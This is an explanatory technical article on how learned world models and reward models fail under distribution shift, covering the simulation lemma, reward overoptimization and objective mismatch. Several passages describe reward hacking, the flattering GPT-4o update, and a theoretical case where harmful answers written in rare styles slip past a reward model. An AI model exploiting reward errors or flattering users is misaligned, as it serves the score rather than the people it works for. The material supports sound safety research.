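# Constraining learned world models and reward models under distribution shift

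## World models, reward models and the ways their inputs shift

A world model is a learned model that predicts a system's next state, and often a reward, from its current state and an action. A reward model is a learned model that scores how good a state, action or response is, usually after training on human comparisons. Robotics groups use world models to train controllers without risking a robot on every attempt. AI companies use reward models to train chat assistants in qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula. In both cases, an optimization procedure searches for behavior that the learned model rates highly. But engineers fit these models to limited data, and the search tends to arrive at behavior that the data barely contain.

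This mismatch between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use is called distribution shift. A walking robot and a chat assistant show most of what can go wrong.

### A robot that learns to walk inside a world model

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with three motors per leg. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained a neural network to predict the robot's motion, then trained a walking controller on those predictions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt the network and tested its output. The state describes the robot at one instant with 45 numbers: the body's velocity, its turning rate and the direction of gravity (three numbers each), and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. An action is a set of 12 target joint positions, sent 50 times a second. The walking controller, or policy, is the rule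 that chooses the actions. It is a small neural network whose inputs are sensor readings and a requested walking speed.

Each step earns a reward, which in this system comes from a handwritten formula. The largest positive term grows as the body's velocity approaches the requested one, and other terms subtract for knee contacts, high torques and a tilted body. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected discounted return,

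$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (two seconds) ahead counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, of an immediate one.

In their survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution with learned parameters $\theta$:

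$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The model takes the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ (what the sensors will report) and the reward. A single set of readings often leaves out something that affects what happens next, such as which feet are carrying weight, so models commonly infer the state from recent history. The ANYmal network takes the last 32 states and actions as input.

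Some world models predict in physical units, as joint angles, speeds and torques. A latent world model instead predicts in a compact learned representation. This suits a robot with a camera, because most pixels in an image are irrelevant to the task. Dreamer, a family of systems that learn behavior entirely from latent predictions, and DeepMind's MuZero both work this way. MuZero's model predicts only the quantities needed for planning.

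Training a policy in a world model requires running the model for many steps. At each step, the policy picks an action for the current state, and the model predicts the next state, which becomes its next input. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. Li and colleagues ran 4,096 rollouts in parallel, each 100 steps long, for every policy update. Researchers call this training "in imagination" and the reward collected there the imagined return. No real robot moves during this training, and nothing corrects a wrong prediction before the next one builds on it.

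This is also an example of offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. For one experiment, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of real walking, or roughly 180,000 state transitions. The recording contained no falls or collisions because a competent policy controlled the walking. They found that this data alone was not quite enough for stable training, partly because it lacked foot-contact labels, and they recommend adding simulated data that includes them.

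### A chat assistant trained against a reward model

A chat assistant can be described in the same terms, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this framing in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that most methods treat prompts as independent of one another. Each episode then ends after one response, so there is no next state to predict. This removes the need for a world model, but the reward still has to be learned.

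People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or to grade one on a scale. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which the question is "Who is the president of South Africa?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. A reward model is trained on many thousands of such choices to produce a score $r(x,y)$ for any response $y$ to any prompt $x$.

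The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_0$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73 percent probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring response. With a difference of 3, the probability is 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma$ of the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response. For the scores 2 and 1, that loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not.

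Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a score has no meaning by itself.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect human preferences between them and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty keeps the optimized policy from moving too far from a reference policy, which is usually the initial fine-tuned model. Commercial practice is more complicated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on reward signals from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the resulting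 behavior.

RLHF is partly offline. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but in the standard procedure no person labels them. Instead, a reward model trained on comparisons between older responses scores them all.

### Two ways for the inputs to shift

Environment shift occurs when the outside world, or the people using a system, differ from those in the training data. A familiar example in robotics is the gap between simulation and hardware, where a policy trained with a simulator's friction and motor response has to walk with real friction and motors. Policies can still transfer despite this gap. *Robotic World Model* (2025) presents the original version of the ANYmal system, which produced policies that ran on ANYmal D and a humanoid, the Unitree G1, without further training. The robots stayed upright under unexpected impacts.

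A chat assistant's environment is its users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts to OpenAI's models by date, type of user and region. They fine-tuned small open models on one group of prompts, tested them on another, and compared them with copies of the same models fine-tuned on data that matched the test. Across 192 such pairings, the mismatched models lost 73 percent of the comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the mismatch was between user groups. Evenly matched models would lose at most half. GPT-4o, rather than a person, judged the comparisons. The study tested assistants, not reward models, but a reward model in the same product would face the same change in prompts.

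Reward models can also fail on changes that look trivial to a reader. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a small controlled test in which researchers trained reward models on a few handwritten responses and then paraphrased the responses. Ordinary reward models, which have a separate output for the score, still ranked every pair correctly. Implicit reward models, which derive the score from a language model's word probabilities, ranked about 2 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

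Policy-induced shift occurs when optimizing a policy against the model leads the policy to states or responses that were rare in the training data. The model's inputs can therefore change even if the world does not.

In Singh's experiments, the rebuilt world models were trained on 200 seconds of flawless trotting, 10,000 rows without a fall. Policies trained in three of those models reached imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but fell in every episode of a separate physics simulation. A policy trained in the network that the original authors had released reached an imagined return of only 2.07 and fell in 10 percent of episodes (two later ones fell in 37 percent). The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original authors' own walking policy. The rebuilt models almost never predicted a fall because their training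 data contained none.

That result partly reflects some environment shift, because Singh built the test physics by hand and it differs from the simulator that produced the recording. This shift cannot be the main cause, because the original authors' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes under the same test physics. A bigger dataset is not guaranteed to fix the problem. Singh trained new world models on 6 million transitions, including plenty of bad walking, but their policies still did not walk. Singh attributes this failure partly to mistakes in the training setup.

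In the chat assistant, policy-induced shift starts with the first update. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model of limited size cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses it was shown, which came from the starting policy. A different fit is generally best for the new policy's responses, and even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses would not close this gap. In a two-dimensional toy problem where they could compute the true reward, the reward model ranked the starting policy's actions well. As the policy changed, the reward model grew less accurate, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

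### Why a search for high scores finds errors

Environment shift, such as new users or a slippery floor, may make a model's predictions too high or too low, with no consistent tendency toward either. Policy-induced shift is worse in this respect because the policy moves toward inputs that the model overrates.

Suppose a model's score for an action is its true value plus an error, and take 100 actions of equal true value whose errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on average, but the action with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 actions, that rises to about 3.9. Underrated actions don't cause the same problem, because the search passes over them. A more intensive search selects larger errors, and reinforcement learning searches intensively because each update moves the policy a little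 further toward higher scores. Errors also tend to be largest where data are sparse, so the highest scores are often far from the data.

Model exploitation occurs when a policy gains predicted reward from a world model's errors instead of from real success. The corresponding term for reward models is overoptimization, which means optimizing past the point where true quality stops rising. People often call the resulting behavior reward hacking. The errors can be mundane. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, gives the example of a reward model that treats length as a sign of quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents one that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

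Even a slight bias in a reward signal can change how a model writes. Users of ChatGPT began to notice goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, that signal tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures above answers to the same problem that didn't. Reinforcement learning made these once-rare metaphors common. They then appeared in conversations without the Nerdy setting too, and some of the resulting text went back into the training data of later models.

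### Coverage and the two kinds of uncertainty

Coverage is how much of a policy's behavior the training data represents, so it depends on both the policy and the dataset. Singh's 10,000 rows cover the policy that produced them very well but the failed policies badly. They also cover few of the tasks, since only 12.8 percent of the walking commands used in policy training were near one of the 21 commands in the recording.

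Formally, a language model covers every possible response, because it gives each one a probability above zero. In practice, a response that the starting policy would produce once in a billion samples will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of a hundred thousand comparisons.

A reward model can also be wrong where its data coverage is good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check. The ratings came from real users reacting to real answers, so more of them would probably have carried the same preference.

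Thin coverage produces epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing data or knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness in the outcome itself, so more data cannot remove it. For example, a foot that lands on loose gravel may slip or hold, and even a perfect world model could only predict the probability of each. But if a model's data contain no falls, its uncertainty about how a fall unfolds is epistemic, and a few recorded falls would begin to reduce it.

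A reward model's output can hide whether its uncertainty comes from disagreement among people or from a lack of relevant data. A predicted preference of 73 percent may mean that the model has fitted thousands of similar comparisons in which 27 people in 100 chose the other response, or that it is extrapolating to a style nobody ever compared. A developer should hesitate to optimize against the prediction only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires another measurement, such as the disagreement among several models trained on the same data.

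Anyone building either system therefore starts by estimating how much a prediction error can reduce real performance, since some errors are harmless and others make the robot fall. Known structure, such as a symmetry of the body or a law of physics, can then rule out some errors before any data are collected. Where errors remain possible, the builder measures the epistemic uncertainty and constrains the decision accordingly, by planning with low estimates, reducing doubtful rewards or keeping the policy near its reference. The final tests must include the situations that the new policy itself creates.

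## How prediction errors turn into bad decisions

A developer can measure a world model's prediction error at each step, but cares about how much return the resulting policy loses. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, uses this per-step error to bound the difference between the return a model predicts for a policy and the return the policy actually gets.

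### The simulation lemma

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the model's largest error in predicting a reward. Let $\epsilon_p$ be its largest error in predicting the next state, measured in total variation, the share of probability the model puts on the wrong outcomes. If a foot slips 3 percent of the time and the model predicts 2 percent, the total variation is 0.01.

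Write $V(s)$ for the true expected return of a fixed policy from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ for the model's prediction of it. Each is the reward for the current step plus the discounted return from the next state:

$$V(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}[\hat V(s')],$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]$, gives

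$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\underbrace{r(s)-\hat r(s)}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big)}_{\text{transition error}}+\underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')-\hat V(s')]}_{\text{gap at the next state}}.$$

The reward error is at most $\epsilon_r$. For the transition error, note that no return can exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\epsilon_p$ of the probability from the best state to the worst therefore changes the expected return by at most $\epsilon_p/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap at any state, the gap at the next state contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. So

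$$\Delta\le\epsilon_r+\frac{\gamma\epsilon_p}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If a model predicts rewards perfectly and has a transition error of 0.01, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the largest possible return is 10 and the bound is 0.9, which is useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the ANYmal system, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing.

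The loss from transition errors grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the model can predict a wrong next state at every step, and each such mistake can lose the whole remaining return. A reward error affects only the step on which it occurs. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at each step reduces the return by at most 1 out of a possible 100.

Part of the 99 comes from the proof and not from the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard argument lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. At least 99 percent of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $0.99^t$ remains. In the notation used here, their bound is

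$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_p)}.$$

For the same model, this bound gives 0.83 out of 10 and 49.7 out of 100. Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example that reaches the bound, so no better one exists in terms of these quantities. In a robot version of their example, the robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, but the model contains no falls. The model predicts a return of 100, while the robot earns 50.3 on average. The rebuilt ANYmal models, which almost never predicted a fall, had this kind of error.

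The lemma compares two estimates for one policy, whereas a developer uses the model to choose between policies. Suppose the model ranks policy A highest but policy B is actually best. The regret, meaning the true return lost by choosing A, is at most the amount by which the model underestimates B plus the amount by which it overestimates A. Regret can therefore reach twice the lemma's bound. Under the standard lemma, that is 1.8 out of 10 for the model above at a discount factor of 0.9.

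### The states on which the model has to be accurate

The error $\epsilon_p$ in the lemma is the maximum over all states and actions, including unrecorded ones, whereas training reduces the average error over the recorded ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the maximum error is hard to keep small, or even to assess, in practice.

A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the maximum with an average. For a known reward, the gap is at most

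$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where TV is the total variation and $\hat d_\pi$ describes how often policy $\pi$ reaches each state and action in the model's rollouts. Errors in places the policy never reaches now cost nothing. But $\pi$ is the newly optimized policy, so its states are subject to policy-induced shift. A developer can generate as many of the new policy's imagined states as needed. Measuring the model's error there is harder, because it requires knowing what the real robot would have done next.

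*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) relates the measured error to the error that affects decisions using a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state-action pair more often than the pair appears in the data. The worst gap is at most $\kappa$ times a bound based on the average error in the data.

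Suppose stumbles make up 0.1 percent of a recording and the model gets every stumble completely wrong. Stumbles then add only 0.001 to its average error. Under a new policy that stumbles 10 percent of the time, they add 0.1, a hundred times as much. If the recording contains no stumbles, $\kappa$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

### How errors compound when outputs become inputs

A world model is usually trained to predict from real states, but in a rollout every prediction after the first starts from a state the model predicted. Even if the error rate stays at 1 percent per step, the guaranteed overlap between the model's distribution and the real one falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, after 100 steps.

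The system's dynamics can also magnify an early mistake. Suppose a model mispredicts a robot's tilt by 0.001 degrees at each step, always in the same direction. If the dynamics carry each error forward unchanged, the predicted tilt is off by 0.1 degrees after 100 steps. If a stabilizing controller shrinks deviations by 10 percent per step, the total error stays below 0.01 degrees. But when a robot has begun to topple, deviations grow. If they grow by 10 percent per step, the same calculation gives an error of about 138 degrees after 100 steps, and the prediction is useless long before then.

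The one-step error usually changes during a rollout, although both calculations assume it stays the same. A slightly unrealistic predicted state gives the network an input unlike anything in its training data, so its next error tends to be larger. This can be hard to notice in latent world models, because the predicted states may drift back toward states like those in the training data while the real system moves to different ones. Some methods limit compounding errors by keeping rollouts short, often under 10 steps.

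Because errors compound, accurate short-range predictions are also weak evidence that a model will plan well over long ranges. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of a latent world model on a task in which a dot must pass through a door between two rooms. The versions with lower one-step error planned better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate version planned best, and the other two ended farther from the goal than random actions did. The comparison used one task and one training run per version, so this reversal may not be typical.

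### What the lemma becomes for a reward model

A chat assistant's episodes last one response, so we can set $\gamma$ to 0 in the simulation lemma. This leaves only the reward error $\epsilon_r$, and errors don't compound across steps. But $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error on any possible response, while training controls only the average error on the responses in the data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a reward model's low average error is enough to ensure low regret. An error-regret mismatch, in their terms, occurs when a reward model has low error on its training distribution but the policy that is optimal under that model has high regret. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

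Let $D$ be the distribution of state-action pairs (for a chat assistant, prompts and responses) on which the reward model learns. Fix an allowed error $\epsilon$ and an allowed regret $L$. The distribution $D$ is safe if, for every reward model $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\operatorname{range}R}\right]\le\epsilon,$$

every policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ has true regret below $L$. Here $R$ is the true reward and $\operatorname{range}R$ is the difference between its highest and lowest values. A single reward model that meets the error limit and leads to a bad policy is enough to make $D$ unsafe.

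Their Theorem 3.1 shows that if $D$ gives every state-action pair a probability above zero, then some error limit $\epsilon>0$ makes $D$ safe. If the average error is $\epsilon$, the error on any one pair is at most $\epsilon/D(s,a)$, as a fraction of the reward range. Shrinking $\epsilon$ therefore brings the reward model closer to the true reward on every pair, until its best policy is good enough.

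Proposition 3.2 gives an error limit that is sufficient:

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot\min_{(s,a)}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $\operatorname{range}J$ is the difference in true return between the best and the worst policy. The limit depends on the rarest pair in the distribution. Suppose that pair has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1. Since $\operatorname{range}J$ can be at most $\operatorname{range}R/(1-\gamma)$, the most favorable case is

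$$\epsilon<\frac{10^{-6}\times0.1}{\sqrt2}\approx7\times10^{-8}.$$

The average error has to stay below about 7 parts in 100 million of the reward range. At that level, even if the entire error falls on the rarest pair, the reward model's estimate for that pair is off by only 7 percent of the range. Fluri and colleagues show that a better proof could raise this limit by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. An ordinary test set could not confirm such accuracy, because it would probably not contain the rarest pair.

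### A rare style of harmful answer

In practice, developers have a reward model with some fixed error and need to know whether it is safe to optimize. Proposition 3.3 shows that $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and all the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$.

The proof constructs a misleading reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's state-action pairs, which all get the maximum reward. The error on these pairs is at most the full reward range, and their total probability is below $\epsilon$, so the average error stays below $\epsilon$. Under this model, the bad policy receives the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

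Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from annotators' comparisons to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the training data. The reward model can give harmful answers in one of these rare styles a high score with almost no increase in its average error, and optimization can then steer the chatbot toward giving them.

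More data from the same source would not fix this, and rebalancing the data may not either. By Corollary 3.4, every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with regret of at least $L$ that share no state-action pairs. With an allowed error of 1 percent, 100 separate harmful styles are enough. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so however the dataset is designed, at least one style gets 1 percent of the data or less.

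The KL penalty in RLHF might seem to solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues therefore also analyze policies that maximize $J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\lambda\,\omega(\pi)$, where $J_{\hat R}$ is the return under the learned reward, $\omega$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Under mild conditions, a small enough error then guarantees that the optimized policy beats the reference policy, provided the data cover everything. But Theorem 4.2 repeats the negative result for a deterministic policy with the worst possible true return. The distribution is unsafe if the pairs that this policy visits have a combined probability of at most

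$$\frac{\epsilon}{1+C},$$

where $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the problem, the allowed regret and the penalty. The misleading reward model now has to overrate the bad policy by enough to outweigh the penalty. It can do so within the same average error only if the policy's behavior is rarer still.

A KL penalty grows slowly as a response becomes rarer under the reference policy. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives with probability $p$, the penalty is $\lambda\ln(1/p)$. That is about $14\lambda$ for a one-in-a-million response and $21\lambda$ for a one-in-a-billion response. A given error on the second response adds a thousand times less to the average error, but the penalty is only 50 percent higher. A further theorem shows that, in RLHF with preference comparisons and a KL penalty, the training distribution is unsafe if every prompt has some sufficiently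 bad response that is unlikely enough under the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition, because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

### How much weight to give the worst case

These theorems establish that a misleading reward model exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Fluri's summary acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how much these failures explain the errors seen in practice. It calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

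A less pessimistic kind of analysis considers how far a particular policy has moved from the reference, without requiring accuracy on the rarest response. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy and $\delta$ the reward model's root-mean-square error on its responses to a prompt $x$. For a new policy $\pi$, a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)]\big|\le\delta\sqrt{C_\pi},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

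Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. A policy that keeps only a favored 1 percent of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, has $C_\pi=100$, so the reward model's estimate of the policy's average reward is off by at most 0.1. If a policy instead always gives a single response whose reference probability is one in a million, $C_\pi$ is a million and the bound rises to 10, which is too large to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1.

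So a modest change of policy can be safe even when the data contain very rare responses, but coverage still matters. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that for any method that chooses among sampled responses, there are a true reward and a reward model for which the regret is at least an amount set by two things: the reward model's average error and how well the base policy covers the policy used for comparison.

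That result still allows for an unlucky reward model, whereas a truly average-case analysis would treat the errors as random. If the errors were independent and equally large for all responses, searching more widely would only slowly increase how much the top response is overrated, which may be tolerable if the errors are small. Real errors are unlikely to meet these conditions, since a reward model that misjudges one emoji-filled answer will probably misjudge others like it. Liu and colleagues still list the way optimization amplifies estimation error as an open problem in RLHF.

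The worst case is therefore a poor prediction of what will happen in the next training run. In the toy problem of Ackermann and colleagues, for example, the true reward rose before it fell, and measurements of overoptimization in language models show a similar pattern. But the theorems do rule out the common argument that a reward model is safe to optimize if its average error on held-out comparisons is low.

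### Why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

The damage from a prediction error depends on how much it changes decisions, which can be a lot for a small error and not at all for a large one. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises because a world model is trained to predict accurately but used to choose good actions. In one test, they started with a model that a controller used to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly.

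That search was deliberately adversarial. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) isolate the cause more directly in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their test world is an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a randomly moving object.

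Wang and colleagues built world models that follow the true rules and then add noise to chosen parts of the prediction. A planner searched four moves ahead in each model, took the best first move in the real grid, and searched again. With noise only on the distractions, the model's total error was 0.151 and the agent reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes, as often as with a perfect model. The total error was nearly the same, 0.152, when the noise was mostly on the six numbers that matter, but the agent reached the goal in 37 percent of episodes.

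Which errors matter depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues used a color that had been a distraction to indicate which of two goals was safe, noise on that color cut success from 97 to 82 percent. Noise on the relevant numbers did more damage when the planner searched further ahead, while noise on the distractions did none at any depth.

Networks trained on recorded moves failed in less obvious ways. One was trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. After a pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying the key. The true value was 1, and opening the door required at least 0.5, so every imagined route to the goal ended at a locked door and the agent never succeeded. The network's total error was no higher than that of noisy models with which the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time.

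Training on the right variables was not enough either. A network that learned only the six relevant numbers had a total error of 0.102 but succeeded in only 4 percent of episodes, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. Another network, with a total error of 0.355, succeeded in 70 percent. The measure that Wang and colleagues propose, which counts only errors on relevant variables, also ranked the 4 percent network as the best. It predicted success very well among the artificial noise models but did not rank the trained networks correctly. The grid is tiny, and the planner had the exact value of every state, so the percentages should not carry over to a robot.

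Experiments with larger models suggest another reason for the mismatch. A planner compares actions, so an error that shifts all the predicted outcomes in the same way may leave their order unchanged. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of latent world model on four simulated tasks, with 300 candidate action sequences from each starting state. They split each model's error into a part common to all candidates and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. In six of those 14, the model ranked the candidates better when only the differing part was corrected than when only the common part was, even though the first correction left more total error.

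The common part of the error can still do harm. In a separate test that carried out the chosen actions with another model, correcting the common part worked better than the other correction on two tasks. Both corrections used the real outcomes, which a planner doesn't have, so they can diagnose errors but can't repair a model in use.

The mismatch also appears in agents built on language models. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes training such agents to predict their next observation in a text-based household game. Replacing the correct observations with mismatched ones lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8 percent but changed success on a single attempt by only 2.75 percent. In this case, much of the benefit of training on predictions did not depend on the predictions being right.

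One response is to make a model most accurate where decisions depend on it. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing a good path in advance. Dann and colleagues instead train a second policy to find the model's errors, then collect new data there and retrain the model. On a simulated pendulum, this raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081. In a separate test on four control tasks, new policies trained entirely in the resulting models came close to the best possible real return on all four, while those trained in conventionally learned models failed on three. Building either kind of model took a million steps in the real environment, which isn't an option for a developer who has only an hour of recorded walking.

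## Building known structure into a world model

A structural prior is knowledge from outside the training data that is built into a model's form or training. For example, a developer with only an hour of recordings of a robot walking also knows that its left side mirrors its right, that its joints have a maximum speed, and that gravity acts on it even if the recordings contain no falls. Building in this knowledge can rule out wrong predictions even for states that nobody recorded. Stronger assumptions rule out more predictions but do more damage if they are false.

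### Bounded updates

The weakest assumption is that the state changes by a limited amount at each step. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, enforce this with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal numbers. Their network computes $k$ features $\psi(s,a)$ from the state and action, and uses them to predict the change in state:

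$$\hat s_{t+1}=s_t+W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\psi(s_t,a_t))\big).$$

Here LN is layer normalization, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. Layer normalization subtracts the features' mean and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the $k$ results then add up to $k$, so the feature vector has length $\sqrt k$. Zeroing the negative features can only shorten it, and $W$ can stretch it by at most a factor $\|W\|$. Adding up the largest possible steps gives a limit for a whole rollout:

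$$\|\hat s_{t+1}-s_t\|\le\sqrt k\,\|W\|,\qquad \|\hat s_{t+H}-s_t\|\le H\sqrt k\,\|W\|.$$

With 256 normalized features and $\|W\|=0.05$, for example, the predicted state can move at most 0.8 per step and 80 in 100 steps, however unfamiliar the inputs become. Without normalization, a large predicted state can produce large features, which in turn can change the state even more.

Ni and colleagues compared designs with and without normalization on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The predicted states diverged after about 10 steps without normalization, but their size stayed bounded with it.

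This bounds the size of the predictions but doesn't make them accurate. For example, a model that predicts a robot frozen in mid-fall satisfies the bound. Ni and colleagues found that errors late in a rollout can still grow exponentially, since a tiny error can double many times before it reaches the bound. The assumption has little downside, although too low a bound would keep the model from predicting sudden changes, such as a foot striking the ground.

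### Training on multi-step predictions

Multi-step training prepares a model for rollouts by feeding its own predictions back in during training and penalizing the error at each of $H$ steps:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|\hat s_{t+h}-s_{t+h}\|^2.$$

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about safety guarantees, measured how much this matters for a latent world model that works from camera images. A single image shows where an arm is but not how fast it is moving, so the model's latent state combines the encoded image with its recent changes. This makes the state approximately Markov, meaning it contains nearly everything from the past that matters for the next step. On Reacher, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm must reach a goal pose, the full method succeeded in 83.5 percent of 200 episodes. Training on single steps cut the success rate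 to 24.5 percent, and replacing the Markov state with a predictor that reads a short history cut it to 1.0 percent.

The test episodes came from the same task as the training data, so the ablation doesn't show how the model would behave under new conditions. Multi-step training doesn't guarantee that the model would work well there, because its training rollouts still follow recorded actions.

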